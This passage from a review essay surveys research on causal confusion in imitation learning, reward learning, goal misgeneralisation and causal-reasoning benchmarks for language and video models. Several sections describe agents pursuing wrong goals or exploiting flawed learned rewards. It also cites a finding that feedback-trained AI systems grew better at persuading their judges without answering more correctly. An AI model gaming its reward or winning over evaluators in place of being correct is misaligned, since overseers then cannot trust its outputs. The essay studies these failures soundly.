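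On MountainCar and Hopper, the trials identified the right features after tens of episodes. Another method, which trains an imitator until a second network cannot distinguish its behaviour from the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to match that performance on Hopper. In Pong, the chosen string kept the ball and the paddles and dropped the digit. Asking the expert helped on MountainCar and Hopper but not on the Atari games, possibly because agreement with the expert doesn't reliably predict a high score.

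The method needs features that separate the causes from the distractions. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled MountainCar's inputs so that each one mixed several features, the method performed worse. For the Atari games, they first had to train another network to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers, which lowered performance somewhat.

They also explain why statistical tests on the recordings could not replace the experiments. A common test for causes checks whether a feature still carries information about the action once the previous state and action are known. In MountainCar, the previous state and action completely determine the car's current position and velocity, so these true causes add no further information. Once the previous state and action were accounted for, the measured information that position and velocity carried about the action fell from 0.38 and 0.71 bits to 0.01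 and 0.02. The distraction's fell from 0.65 to 0.03, so the test would rule out all three features, including the two true causes.

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, describe a method that needs no rewards and no expert to question, only control over how each demonstration starts. The experimenter randomises the starting state, and the algorithm then blanks out an observed feature unless some part of the starting state is statistically related both to that feature and to the expert's subsequent actions. They prove that the algorithm never removes a feature the expert uses, though it may keep some useless ones. The proof assumes, among other things, that spurious signals do not fool the expert.

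### Copycats

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine added the previous action by hand, but the data often contains it already. A single camera frame does not show how fast other cars are moving, so engineers may give a policy several recent frames. Comparing the frames also reveals what the driver just did. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call a policy that exploits this information a copycat. Their example is a driver who waits at a red light and pulls away when it turns green. A policy that always repeats the previous action is wrong only in the frame where the driver pulls away, but on the road it would wait at the light forever.

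They expected copycats wherever an expert's actions change slowly and can be inferred from recent observations. They trained imitators on six simulated robots, using joint positions from the last two frames, and measured how well a small network could predict each policy's next action from its previous nine. The imitators were more predictable than the expert on every robot. The prediction error was about 8 times smaller for the Hopper imitator than for the expert, and nearly 40 times smaller for the Humanoid imitator. Imitators that repeated themselves more tended to earn less reward, and some simulated cheetahs never started moving. The second frame helped somewhat on most of the robots, but the imitators still performed far worse than the expert.

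Their remedy splits the policy into an encoder, which summarises the frames, and a decoder, which picks an action from the summary. Another network, the adversary, is trained to recover the expert's previous action from the summary, and the encoder is trained to make this difficult. Consecutive actions are usually similar, so removing all information about the previous action would also remove much of what the policy needs to choose the next one. The adversary is therefore also given the next action, so that the encoder has to remove only the information about the previous action that the next action doesn't already provide.

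On Hopper, this made the imitator about ten times worse at predicting held-out actions but raised its reward from 293 to 683. Adding a penalty on the total amount of information in the summary raised the reward to 1,086, compared with the expert's 1,780. Anyone choosing between these policies by held-out error would have picked the one with the lowest reward. On Humanoid, however, the full method only raised the reward from 565 to 671, while the expert scored almost 5,000. The method also requires the designer to know in advance that the previous action is the misleading signal.

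### Asking people what matters

A demonstrator usually knows what they were responding to, and two methods from 2025 record some of this knowledge along with the actions.

*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) used an eye tracker to record where people looked while they played 15 Atari games and drove in a simulator. During training, an extra penalty pushes the network's strongest activations toward the parts of the image the person looked at, and the trained network doesn't need gaze data. On average, the method improved on behavioural cloning by 13% in the ordinary games and by 27% when the previous action appeared on the screen. In the driving simulator, the gain was about 8%.

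The paper's abstract reports a much larger figure, 179%, but this compares the method's gain over cloning with other methods' gains. Gaze training also removes only part of the confusion. In Q\*bert, putting the previous action on the screen cut the cloned policy's score from 8,646 to 3,597, and gaze training raised it only to 5,840. Banayeeanzade and colleagues note that their method does not address the copycat problem. Gaze can show which part of an image matters, but a copycat policy errs by comparing images over time.

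A human teacher can also tell a robot which objects matter. In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) consider a robot that learns to pick up a cup that always stands beside a bowl. From the demonstrations alone, the robot cannot tell whether to reach for the cup or for the place next to the bowl. In their method, the teacher attaches small markers to the important objects and names them aloud. The program blanks out the rest of each image and trains the policy on what remains. A second network then learns to extract the same features from ordinary images, so the robot can work without markers or speech.

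In one study, ten people each had five minutes to teach a robot arm to place a cup under a coffee machine. They gave about eleven demonstrations without the markers and speech, and about nine with them. Dai and colleagues then trained robots on data from equal amounts of teaching time. The robot trained with the markers and speech succeeded in over 77% of tests, compared with about 40% for behavioural cloning. The tests covered only nine arrangements of the objects, repeated over three training runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, briefly explaining the purpose of an action apparently helped more than giving extra demonstrations of it.

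### Confusion or poor coverage?

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) argues that most of the failures in this literature come from covariate shift rather than causal confusion. Covariate shift means that the imitator encounters a different mix of inputs from the expert. Feedback makes the shift worse, since one mistake takes the imitator somewhere the expert rarely went, where it is more likely to make another. If the imitator errs with probability ε on the expert's inputs, it can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps. Repeatedly asking the expert what to do in the situations the imitator reaches reduces this to about Tε. When ε is 1% and T is 100, that reduces the maximum from 100 mistakes, or one at every step, to about one in total.

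Their formal argument is that de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine's examples contain no hidden confounder. In the car, the back-door path runs from the light to the previous action, then to the earlier state of the road, the current state of the road and finally the brake. The imitator can see the current state of the road, which blocks the path. So if the road is all that the driver responds to,

P(brake | road, light) = P(brake | road, do(light)).

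With unlimited recordings covering every combination of road and light, behavioural cloning would therefore learn to ignore the light. In real recordings, the light is hardly ever on when the road is clear, or off when someone has been standing in front of the car for a second. The data contain few examples of those combinations, and the imitator encounters them as soon as it makes a mistake.

As evidence, Spencer and colleagues cloned experts on seven standard control tasks, using 25 demonstrations for each. On most tasks the clone scored close to the expert, for example −108 against −100 on MountainCar and 3,258 against 3,554 on Hopper. These tasks did not include the previous action as an added distraction, so the results mainly show that ordinary benchmarks are too easy to expose the problem. Spencer and colleagues also report repeating some of the earlier experiments in which cloning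 did badly, including de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine's, and getting reasonable results with stronger optimisation and different types of model.

The two explanations make different predictions when a cause of the driver's behavior really is hidden. Suppose the driver also brakes for sirens, which the camera cannot record. If the light is on and the road is clear, the driver may well be braking for a siren and will probably keep braking. The best predictor of the driver's behavior therefore uses the light, no matter how many recordings it is trained on. Spencer and colleagues accept that a hidden confounder would cause poor performance even with infinite data.

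One way to tell the explanations apart is to add more varied demonstrations and use a more capable network. If the imitator catches up with the expert, the problem was coverage or a poor fit. If a gap remains no matter how much data it gets, the expert was probably using something the imitator cannot see. Some of de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine's confounded imitators improved with more demonstrations, while others still failed at the largest number tested, though they might have improved with more. The robots in the copycat experiments are better candidates for true confounding, because their experts could observe velocities and forces that the imitators could not.

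The right remedy depends on the diagnosis. When the problem is poor coverage, Spencer and colleagues propose running the imitator in a simulator to see which situations it gets into, then giving more weight to demonstrations of those situations. This works without asking the expert anything further, as long as the expert visited each situation at least occasionally. Reweighting doesn't help when the demonstrations are missing information the expert acted on, such as the sound of a siren.

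### The coin at the end of the level

A system trained by reinforcement learning chooses its own actions and learns their effects, so it would soon learn that waiting for the brake light does not stop the car. But if two things always occurred together, it cannot learn from acting which one earned the reward.

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents tended to go past it and run to the end of the level. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, so they had kept their skills but used them for the wrong goal. This is called goal misgeneralisation. The *International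 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes it from goal misspecification, in which the goal people give a system is an imperfect proxy for what they want. The CoinRun agents pursued the wrong goal even though the reward was exactly what its designers intended.

The agent had experimented with its actions millions of times, but nobody had moved the coin, so "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand wall" predicted the same reward in every training level. Each level ended when the agent touched the coin, so it could not learn that reaching the wall without a coin earned no reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if a training environment is ambiguous between two substantially different goals, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one in new situations.

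This failure may not show in the score. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way did not seek out the coin, yet it collected 59% of randomly placed coins. A baseline agent collected 55.5%, because many coins lie on the way to the wall. The trained agent's small advantage may have come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Separating the two goals even slightly during training can help a lot. Langosco and colleagues found that agents ignored the coin less often when more training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) placed the coin at random within the rightmost 20% of each level, and their agent could then find coins anywhere.

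*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) works out how rare the informative levels can be before training may fail. Suppose a mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes where the total reward is between 0 and 1, and the cheese is in the corner in all but 1% of the mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so if training stops once the mouse is within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may stop with this mouse. In general, the theorem shows that the wrong goal can survive whenever the share of informative levels is no larger than the training error, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

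Their remedy is to train for the lowest worst-case regret instead of the highest average reward. An adversary looks for the mazes in which the mouse's reward falls furthest short of the best possible policy's. A mouse that ignores the cheese does worst when the cheese is far from the corner, so it keeps getting those mazes until it learns to look for the cheese. If training brings the worst-case regret to within ε of the lowest achievable, the mouse's average reward is within ε of the best possible on any mix of mazes the adversary could have chosen. In grid-world experiments, existing methods of this kind misgeneralised less than standard training, but they did not always find a policy with the lowest worst-case regret.

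The adversary works like an automated experimenter that moves the cheese and keeps the rest of the task the same. This requires a simulator that can move the cheese and a reward that is still correct in the unusual mazes. A designer who did not anticipate where the cheese might appear may not have built a simulator that can put it there.

### When the reward is learned too

For many tasks, nobody can write down a correct reward. A common alternative is to show people pairs of behaviours, ask which they prefer, and train a reward model to predict their choices. The usual formula for the probability that someone prefers behaviour B to behaviour A is

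P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))],

where r is the total reward that the model assigns to a behaviour. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to maximise r. Causal confusion can now enter one step earlier, because the reward model may learn to reward something that merely accompanied the preferred behaviours.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this with three simulated robot arms, which reached for a target, fed a person with a spoon, and scratched a person's itch, respectively. Each task had a known true reward, which they used to generate 52,326 preferences between behaviours of varying quality. They trained a reward model on these preferences, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

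| | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | 97% | 98% | 93% |
| Learned reward: policy trained on it | 45 | 277 | 17 |
| Learned reward: policy trained on true reward | 3 | 124 | 10 |
| True reward: policy trained on learned reward | −43 | −27 | −47 |
| True reward: policy trained on it | −6 | 129 | 248 |
| Success: policy trained on learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
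| Success: policy trained on true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |

The reward models were accurate on new pairs, but the policies trained on them did badly. In each task, the reward model scored the bad policy higher than the good one, so the problem was not that reinforcement learning failed to find high rewards.

The reaching arm learned to fold up and spin. In the training data, faster joint movements went with slightly higher rewards, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. This hardly affected the predicted reward at the modest speeds in the data, but a policy can move the joints so much faster that even a small weight outweighs everything else. The feeding arm moved the spoon toward the back of the person's head. In nearly every training example, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so a lower signed distance meant the spoon was closer. The model therefore kept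 giving higher rewards as the distance fell below zero, after the spoon had passed the mouth.

These two mistakes need different remedies. In the reaching task, speed had no effect on the true reward, and removing such distractor features from the model's input improved performance drastically. Removing distractors did not help with feeding, because the spoon's position does affect the true reward and the model had learned the wrong relationship between the two.

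Tien and colleagues also varied the quality of the data. With some kinds of noise in the preferences, accuracy on new pairs stayed the same or rose, but the resulting policies got much worse. One set of models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5%. Hiding information about the food cut the feeding robot's success rate from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping any food on it. The learned reward was at fault, since a policy trained on the true reward with the same information hidden still succeeded 99% of the time. They also tried penalising the policy for straying from the training data, but their version of the penalty made performance worse.

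A reward model can also reward steps on the way to a goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses an earlier experiment in which an agent played the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward. The player has to use a ladder to get a key, and the paper explains that the reward model had learned to reward being at the top of the ladder because a real reward usually followed. The agent stayed there indefinitely. Unlike the spinning arm's speed, the ladder does help to cause success, but it has no value if the agent never leaves it. In all of these cases, the system maximised a wrong reward without interfering with the process that produced it.

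Choosing better comparisons can prevent some of these mistakes. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid worlds with misleading correlations. In one, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves. The water becomes calm when the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, so a reward model may learn to reward calm water rather than reaching the goal. An agent can then earn the reward by standing still anywhere.

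Their method looks for the behaviour whose ranking would most reduce the model's uncertainty and asks a person to place it among those already ranked. In a grid with lava, this raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7 and made results much more consistent across training runs. The standard method did badly on average because some of its runs relied on the wrong feature. The new method had the highest average return on five of the six tasks, and every method did badly on the sixth. With only five runs per task, the statistical evidence is modest. The method can only choose among behaviours already in the dataset, so it could not help if the agent in every recording stopped only at the goal.

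Developers of language models use the same basic method, but people compare answers instead of robot movements. The misleading features could include an answer's length or confident tone, if these tend to accompany good answers without making them good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became better at persuading the people judging them, but no better at answering correctly.

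A result like this could have two explanations. The reward model may have generalized wrongly from sound judgements, or it may have accurately learned the judgements of people who were themselves fooled. One way to tell is to rewrite answers so that only their tone changes, then check whether the reward model's scores and the evaluators' judgements change. If only the scores change, the error is in the reward model, and training it on comparisons between answers that differ only in tone should help to correct it. If both change, more comparisons by the same people would reinforce the error.

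## Can a network learn what interventions do from passive data?

While a language model is learning to predict a fixed collection of text, it can't run experiments such as rewriting an answer so that only its tone changes, or moving the coin in CoinRun. Some researchers conclude that a system trained this way will learn correlations and make mistakes when it starts to act. Others reply that the text includes records of people's experiments, often with explanations of the results, and that a network can learn from these what causes what and how to find out.

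### Would more data be enough?

*Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis*, a 2022 post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, makes the pessimistic case. It argues against the idea that ever larger networks, trained on ever more data to make simple predictions, will become generally competent. In its example, a person tends to wear shorts and buy ice cream when the sun is out. On days when they wear shorts, they buy ice cream 90% of the time if it is sunny and 25% of the time if it isn't. The model has data on the person's clothes but not on the weather.

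Suppose 80% of shorts days in one town are sunny. The right prediction given shorts is then 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 25% = 77%. In another town only 20% of shorts days are sunny, so the right prediction is 38%. A model trained on equal amounts of data from both towns will predict 57.5% and be wrong in both. More data from the same mixture will not help unless the records are labeled by town. None of these percentages is the effect of persuading someone to put on shorts. The post's guess is that this effect is weak and possibly negative, since a person with bare legs is already cooler.

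The post's main concern was that when a model trained to predict is then used to act, its actions create situations that were missing from its training data. According to the post, this is most likely to stop models from reasoning with human concepts and least likely to stop them from becoming highly competent. If so, alignment would suffer more than capability.

One commenter replied that people often write about causality, so a model has to learn both general principles (correlation is not causation) and particular facts (the moon causes tides) to predict their text well. The commenter thought such a model might even be able to predict what goes wrong when a model like itself begins to act, and added that most of their own causal knowledge also came from books and papers. A reply defending the post said that models would probably learn to imitate causal talk, but that the imitation might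 not be robust and might not reflect how they reasoned internally.

Another commenter suggested that a deep network could work out for itself that a hidden factor caused the shorts, the sunscreen and the ice cream. The reply was that a network trained on static data can guess at such factors but can't check which guess is right. That claim seems too strong for a network trained on text, because someone will have written about the sun's role. It is more convincing for a process that nobody has described.

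Commenters also disagreed about how scale affects misleading correlations. One expected larger models to discard them, because the true causal structure would compress the data better. Another expected a model to learn the causal structure and keep the correlations, since both reduce its prediction error. The second view fits the training objective better. When a text mentions shorts but not the weather, the shorts are good evidence about ice cream, and a model that ignored them would predict worse. On this view, a well-trained model learns both P(y | x) and P(y | do(x)), and the danger is that it will use the wrong one.

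The post left open whether further training could fix the problem. More training of the same kind on data from the new setting might teach the model only that setting's correlations. Training on the results of the model's own actions is more promising. A later post, *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress*, similarly argues that a model that will interact with the world needs to predict P(x | do(a)), and that a static copy of the internet may be the wrong thing to scale. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models on the results of the models' own actions, so current models' abilities don't show how much they would have learned from static text alone. Smaller, controlled experiments are a better way to measure that.

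### Watching an expert experiment

Lampinen and colleagues used behavioural cloning to train a network to predict an expert program's actions. The network never acted during training. Each episode had five numerical variables, A to E, connected by a new random causal graph. The expert spent the first five steps setting each variable in turn to 4 or −4 and recording what happened to the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and used these results to choose the best intervention.

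In the training episodes, D never affected E, even indirectly, although a common cause could make the two correlated. In the test episodes, E depended mostly on D. The network, now choosing its own actions, set each variable in turn, found the link from D to E, and used it when the goal was to raise E. It earned close to the maximum reward. Its actions were closer to the best ones than to those of any of four simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value so far or choosing the variable most correlated with the goal.

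This works because the network learns a procedure from the recordings. The expert's experiments reveal the graph, and they are easy to copy because they follow a simple order. By the time the expert chooses its final action, everything it knows about the graph is also in the network's input, so the network avoids the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described.

The procedure is of little use without the experiments. Lampinen and colleagues trained one version of the network that could only observe the variables, without intervening, before it received its goal, and another that skipped this phase. Both did much worse than the original, even on the kinds of graph they had trained on, though the version that observed did better than the one that didn't. Since every episode has a new graph, the network can't have stored the answer during training. The causal hierarchy theorem therefore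 applies within each episode, and the network overcomes this limit by collecting its own interventional data. An agent can make up for passive training this way when it can safely experiment, but not when its first attempt would be irreversible.

The network also needed to train on many different graph structures. The original training set contained 1,277. With only 428, the network performed less well on the new link, and with 195 it did poorly and showed signs of overfitting. The network still earned over 75% of the best possible reward when the training graphs had linear effects and the test graphs had nonlinear ones.

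### What explanations add

In another environment, an agent saw objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. In each game, only one of these features mattered, and the agent was not told which. It earned a reward for picking the object that was unique in that feature. It could first experiment by using a magic wand to make an object unique in one feature, then picking up an object to see whether a reward followed. During training, each result came with a written explanation, for example that shape was the feature that mattered, and the network learned to predict both these explanations and the expert's actions. Networks that did not have to predict explanations learned the games less readily.

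Lampinen and colleagues then removed the wand and made the rewarded object unique in all three respects at once, so that, as with the coin at the end of the level, it was impossible to tell from the actions and rewards which feature mattered. They later tested the networks with the three unique features on different objects. Networks that had learned to predict explanations about shape chose the object with the unique shape, while those that had learned to predict explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture. Since the recordings were equally ambiguous in both cases, the explanations determined the choice. Text can therefore provide some of the information an experiment would, but a network trained on a mistaken explanation would presumably follow it just as closely.

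Lampinen and colleagues also gave a version of the wand game to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four example games. Only one of three features mattered in each game, and the examples covered two of the three. Chinchilla could then experiment and choose correctly in a new game where the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. Chinchilla is far behind current models, but its result is early evidence that text alone can teach a model to use experiments.

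Small networks can also learn to answer counterfactual questions from examples. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, trained transformers on sequences of pairs generated by y = βx + u, where u is random noise and β stays the same within a sequence. The network had to predict what y would have been in one of the pairs if x had been different. If β is 2 and the pair is x = 3, y = 7, then u must be 1, so changing x to 5 would have made y equal to 11. The transformers came close to the lowest possible error, and they did better when the training sequences were more varied. But x and u were independent, so there was no confounder and the slope of the observed pairs was also the causal slope. The task therefore didn't test whether a network can distinguish a causal relationship from a confounded correlation.

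### When correlation and experiment disagree

Xun created that conflict deliberately. In each of 50 artificial worlds, a hidden factor raised X and lowered Y, while X itself raised Y. In the observational data, Y fell as X rose, even though setting X higher would raise Y. In one world, the correlation between X and Y was −0.86, but an experiment found that X had a clear positive effect on Y.

The models were small transformers with 25.7 million parameters, trained from scratch on records like these. Each model took a few records from a world as input and predicted Y after X was set to each of five values. Xun fitted a line through the predictions and checked whether its slope had the correct sign. The three rows below come from separately trained models. All were trained only on questions about interventions, but the kind of record that came before the question differed between rows.

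| Records in the context | Right direction | Nearly flat | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Both kinds | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventional | 41 | 5 | 4 |

A few noisy records can suggest the wrong direction by chance. Xun estimated that even a perfect line-fitter would get the direction wrong in 26% of single tests, and in 9% if it averaged over eight sets of records, as the models in the table did. Nine percent of 50 worlds is 4.5, so the four errors in the bottom row are about what we would expect from noise.

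Observational records of a world with a hidden confounder do not contain the answer, so the top row is weaker evidence against the models than it looks. The row with both kinds of record is more informative, because those models were given experimental results and still followed the correlation in 19 worlds.

Training on more interventional examples did not fix this. Xun trained six models on observational contexts and raised the share of interventional examples from none to all. The predicted slopes steepened from 0.169 to 0.384 but still had the wrong sign. The models had learned from interventions that X has a sizeable effect on Y, but they took the direction of that effect from the correlation in the context.

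Deleting the observational records from the context of a model trained on both kinds helped, without any retraining. The model got the direction right in 7 of 9 worlds, compared with 4 of 8 when Xun kept those records and doubled the number of interventional ones. These samples are tiny, but a larger test gave a similar result. With four interventional records in the context, the model was right in 31 of 37 worlds when there was one observational record, 22 when there were two, and 17 when there were four. In a further test on 33 worlds, replacing the numbers in the observational records with zeros raised the number of correct answers from 16 to 25, so the model was responding to the records' content as well as their format.

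Relying on correlation makes sense given how the models were trained. In a randomly generated world, most pairs of variables have no hidden common cause, so the correlation usually gives the right direction. A model that uses it will do well on most training examples, just as an imitator does well by watching the brake light.

Xun found that the 41 out of 50 is weaker evidence than it seemed, because raising X raised Y in every training world, so a model could score well by always predicting a positive effect. On worlds adapted from textbook causal graphs, the model with only observational records showed no such bias, but the two with interventional records in their contexts predicted a positive effect almost every time, even where the true effect was negative. Xun then retrained those two on worlds with both positive and negative effects. On worlds like those in its training, the model with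 only interventional records now predicted slopes that averaged 74% of the true ones, so it was using the interventional records. The model with both kinds of record predicted almost no effect. On the textbook graphs, the bias toward positive answers remained.

Xun also repeated the main comparison with models of 0.93 billion parameters. The model trained on both kinds of record got the direction wrong in 14 of the 44 worlds where it gave a readable answer (32%), compared with 3 of 50 (6%) for the model trained only on interventional records. But the larger models mostly predicted nearly flat lines, and even with purely interventional records they were right in only 14 worlds. These models are also still small and were not trained on any English text. The experiments show that a network able to use interventional evidence can fail to do so when a correlation is also present, but they don't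 show how often this happens in a leading language model.

### Recalling a causal fact

A language model can answer a causal question correctly using any of three abilities, and benchmark scores often mix them. It may recall the fact, since its training text covers topics such as smoking, vaccines and interest rates. It may calculate the effect from a graph and numbers in the question. It may also work out what kind of evidence the question calls for and whether the available data provide it.

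In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) tried to measure how much recall contributes, using CLadder, a benchmark from Jin and colleagues (2023). A CLadder question describes a causal graph and some probabilities in words, then asks something like whether drinking coffee will make an alarm more likely to ring. Yu and Zhou replaced the variable names with neutral labels such as X₁ and kept the graph and numbers the same, a change that should not affect a model that calculates its answers.

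The average accuracy of five small open models on interventional questions fell from 61.8% to 54.2%, where guessing would score about 50%. The drop was 21 points on questions about vaccines and 12 points on those about smoking, two subjects about which people have written many causal claims. Accuracy fell by less than three points on counterfactual questions and did not fall on observational ones.

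Yu and Zhou argue that the labels did not simply make everything harder, because accuracy did not drop on observational questions. But the models were already at 51% on those questions, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Substituting the labels also garbled some sentences. In the coffee example, the numbers still referred to people who drink coffee, while the question became whether "X₂ coffee" would raise the chance of ringing X₁. Some of the lost accuracy may come from broken grammar, though the especially large drops on familiar medical topics suggest that recall matters too.

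Nine larger open models, from 70 billion to about a trillion parameters, fell from 64.2% to 57.5%. Yu and Zhou call this their frontier set, but the models had to answer without reasoning first. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, lost only 3.2 points, although about a fifth of its answers were unusable. Yu and Zhou tested no closed models, so their figures are a poor guide to the leading systems.

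The same labels had a much larger effect on e-CARE, a test of everyday causal knowledge, where the nine models fell from 81% to 63%. Nobody can pick the likelier cause of an event without being told what the event is, so this drop doesn't count against the models.

Models recall numbers less reliably than facts. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* asked models questions based on ten large US datasets, such as whether a person of a certain age had ever used marijuana, and compared the spread of each model's answers with the real figures. The 2025 models did poorly overall, so a model with a correct causal graph could still get the size of an effect wrong.

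Recall can also mislead a model when the truth is surprising. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) asked models about policy effects, some of them counter-intuitive. On the harder questions, GPT-4.1 got 43% of the counter-intuitive cases right, compared with 33% for guessing. GPT-5.2 did substantially better than every other model. Across all models, average accuracy was about the same for obvious and counter-intuitive results (68% and 69%), so only some models have this weakness.

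### Calculating from a given graph

Early results on calculation were poor. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 62% on CLadder and the first LLaMA model scored 44%, according to Yu and Zhou. Corr2Cause, published in 2024, tested whether language models could tell if a causal claim followed from a list of stated correlations, and they did little better than chance.

Scores on CLadder have since risen steeply. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, found that current reasoning models regularly exceed 90% on newly generated questions, but that a high score doesn't require any causal reasoning.

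The program that generates CLadder's questions leaves patterns in them. Comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease is enough to answer many questions about an average effect, though some of them list as many as seven probabilities. A random forest, a simple statistical classifier with no built-in knowledge of causality, learned enough such patterns to answer 87% of questions correctly. Clarke and colleagues also trained four language models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters on CLadder questions. The models' accuracy started between 52% and 64%, and all four exceeded 80% after 2,000 examples and 94% after 16,000.

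Clarke and colleagues then deleted the description of the causal graph and the background conditions, which a formal calculation needs. The accuracy of five frontier models fell by 0.6 to 4.2 points. They conclude that the leading models most likely saw CLadder questions in training and learned the patterns.

The deletions show that CLadder doesn't require the graph, but not that the models can't use one. Someone who understood causal inference perfectly but wasn't given the graph would also compare the two probabilities and usually be right. Not requiring the graph is still a serious defect in a test of whether models can tell seeing from doing, because a model that treated every correlation as an effect could do nearly perfectly on a question type whose answers depend on two numbers and a word. Xun's worlds test the distinction much better because the correlation in them always points the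 wrong way.

Models with high scores on CLadder did no better than chance on CounterBench, a newer benchmark with similar questions. This is the stronger evidence for Clarke and colleagues' explanation, because most of the models' skill should have carried over if they were calculating the answers.

### Choosing the right evidence

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that CLadder supplies the causal graph and all the numbers, so it can only measure whether a model calculates correctly. Someone asking a model whether a new policy worked, or an agent predicting the effect of its own next action, usually has no such graph.

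*InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 744 published studies of real policies. The model reads about a policy and the research aim, then designs a study to measure the policy's effect, choosing a method, a comparison group and the variables to control for. One common method, difference-in-differences, compares the change over time in places that adopted a policy with the change in places that did not. To limit how much models could rely on memory, the main test used 74 papers published in 2025.

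GPT-5.1 had the highest overall score, 0.578 out of 1, but it chose the published method only 49.3% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. With a system of several cooperating agents, GPT-5.1's overall score rose to 0.665, and it chose the published method 51.5% of the time.

Always answering "difference-in-differences" would have been right for 42 of the 74 studies (57%), which is more often than either model. The models may be bad at choosing methods, but the descriptions may also have left several methods open, since the choice often depends on what data the researchers could get. The benchmark scores answers by their agreement with the published design, so an equally sound alternative loses points. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier.

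Newer models also have trouble with open-ended questions about what would have happened otherwise. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tests how well models trace the consequences of a change through several interacting mechanisms. GPT-5.5 scored about 65 and Claude Opus 4.7 about 59. Models did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where the mechanisms are more stable.

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) is the most informative test of current models. Each task combines an invented story, a table of artificial data and a question, and the model being tested can write and run code to analyse the data. It can't answer from memory, because a program generates new stories and data from a hidden causal model. Some effects can't be determined from the available information, however much data there is, and the correct response is then to abstain.

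In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Farmers are also more likely to irrigate where water soaks into the ground easily, and these fields erode less even without irrigation. The table does not record how easily water soaks in. Irrigated fields may therefore show little extra erosion even though irrigation is damaging them, much as the clinic's records made a harmful drug look helpful. The model has to identify which recorded variables an analyst must not adjust for, or indicate that adjustment won't work or that the effect can't be determined.

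GPT-6 Astra passed 96% of the tasks that were marked simply right or wrong, including those where it should have abstained. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 passed 81%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 79%. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 69%, but its provider's safety system refused some of the tasks. Each model attempted only about 34 such tasks, three times each, so small differences mean little, but GPT-6 Astra's lead is too large to dismiss. It passed 94% of the tasks on all three attempts.

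It would be hard to get this result by reciting known causal facts or exploiting the patterns in CLadder. At least one current model can read a description of an unfamiliar situation and identify when a correlation isn't enough. But the stories state which important factors are missing from the data, and the instructions list abstaining as a possible answer. An agent reading a company's logs gets neither hint, so it has to suspect for itself that whoever chose the recorded actions knew something the logs leave out.

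## Do video world models respond correctly when one thing is changed?

A video model can generate realistic footage that shows the wrong effect of an action. Suppose a model is given a dashboard photograph and the instruction "brake hard", and it generates a realistic clip of the car braking hard. That clip alone doesn't show whether the word "hard" made any difference. If the model generates the same stopping distance for "brake gently", it has learned what braking looks like, but a planner could not use it to decide how hard to brake.

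A better test uses two videos that start from the same frame and differ in one controlled factor. Whatever depends on that factor must change in the right direction, and everything else must stay the same. A model fails if it ignores the change or if, in a driving video, it gets the braking right but also rearranges the parked cars.

Computer games allow an exact version of this test, because a game engine can run the same moment twice. For *Multiverse Mechanica* (2026), Ness, Cannizzaro and colleagues built a fantasy battle game to do this. They object that developers often conclude from realistic gameplay that a model has learned a game's rules. In their game, a warrior can carry a shield only with a light weapon, so in ordinary footage the warriors who block attacks carry light weapons. A model could therefore generate faultless gameplay without learning whether the shield or the weapon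 stops an attack. To separate their effects, the engine can start two runs from the same state and random seed, with the shield forced on in one and off in the other.

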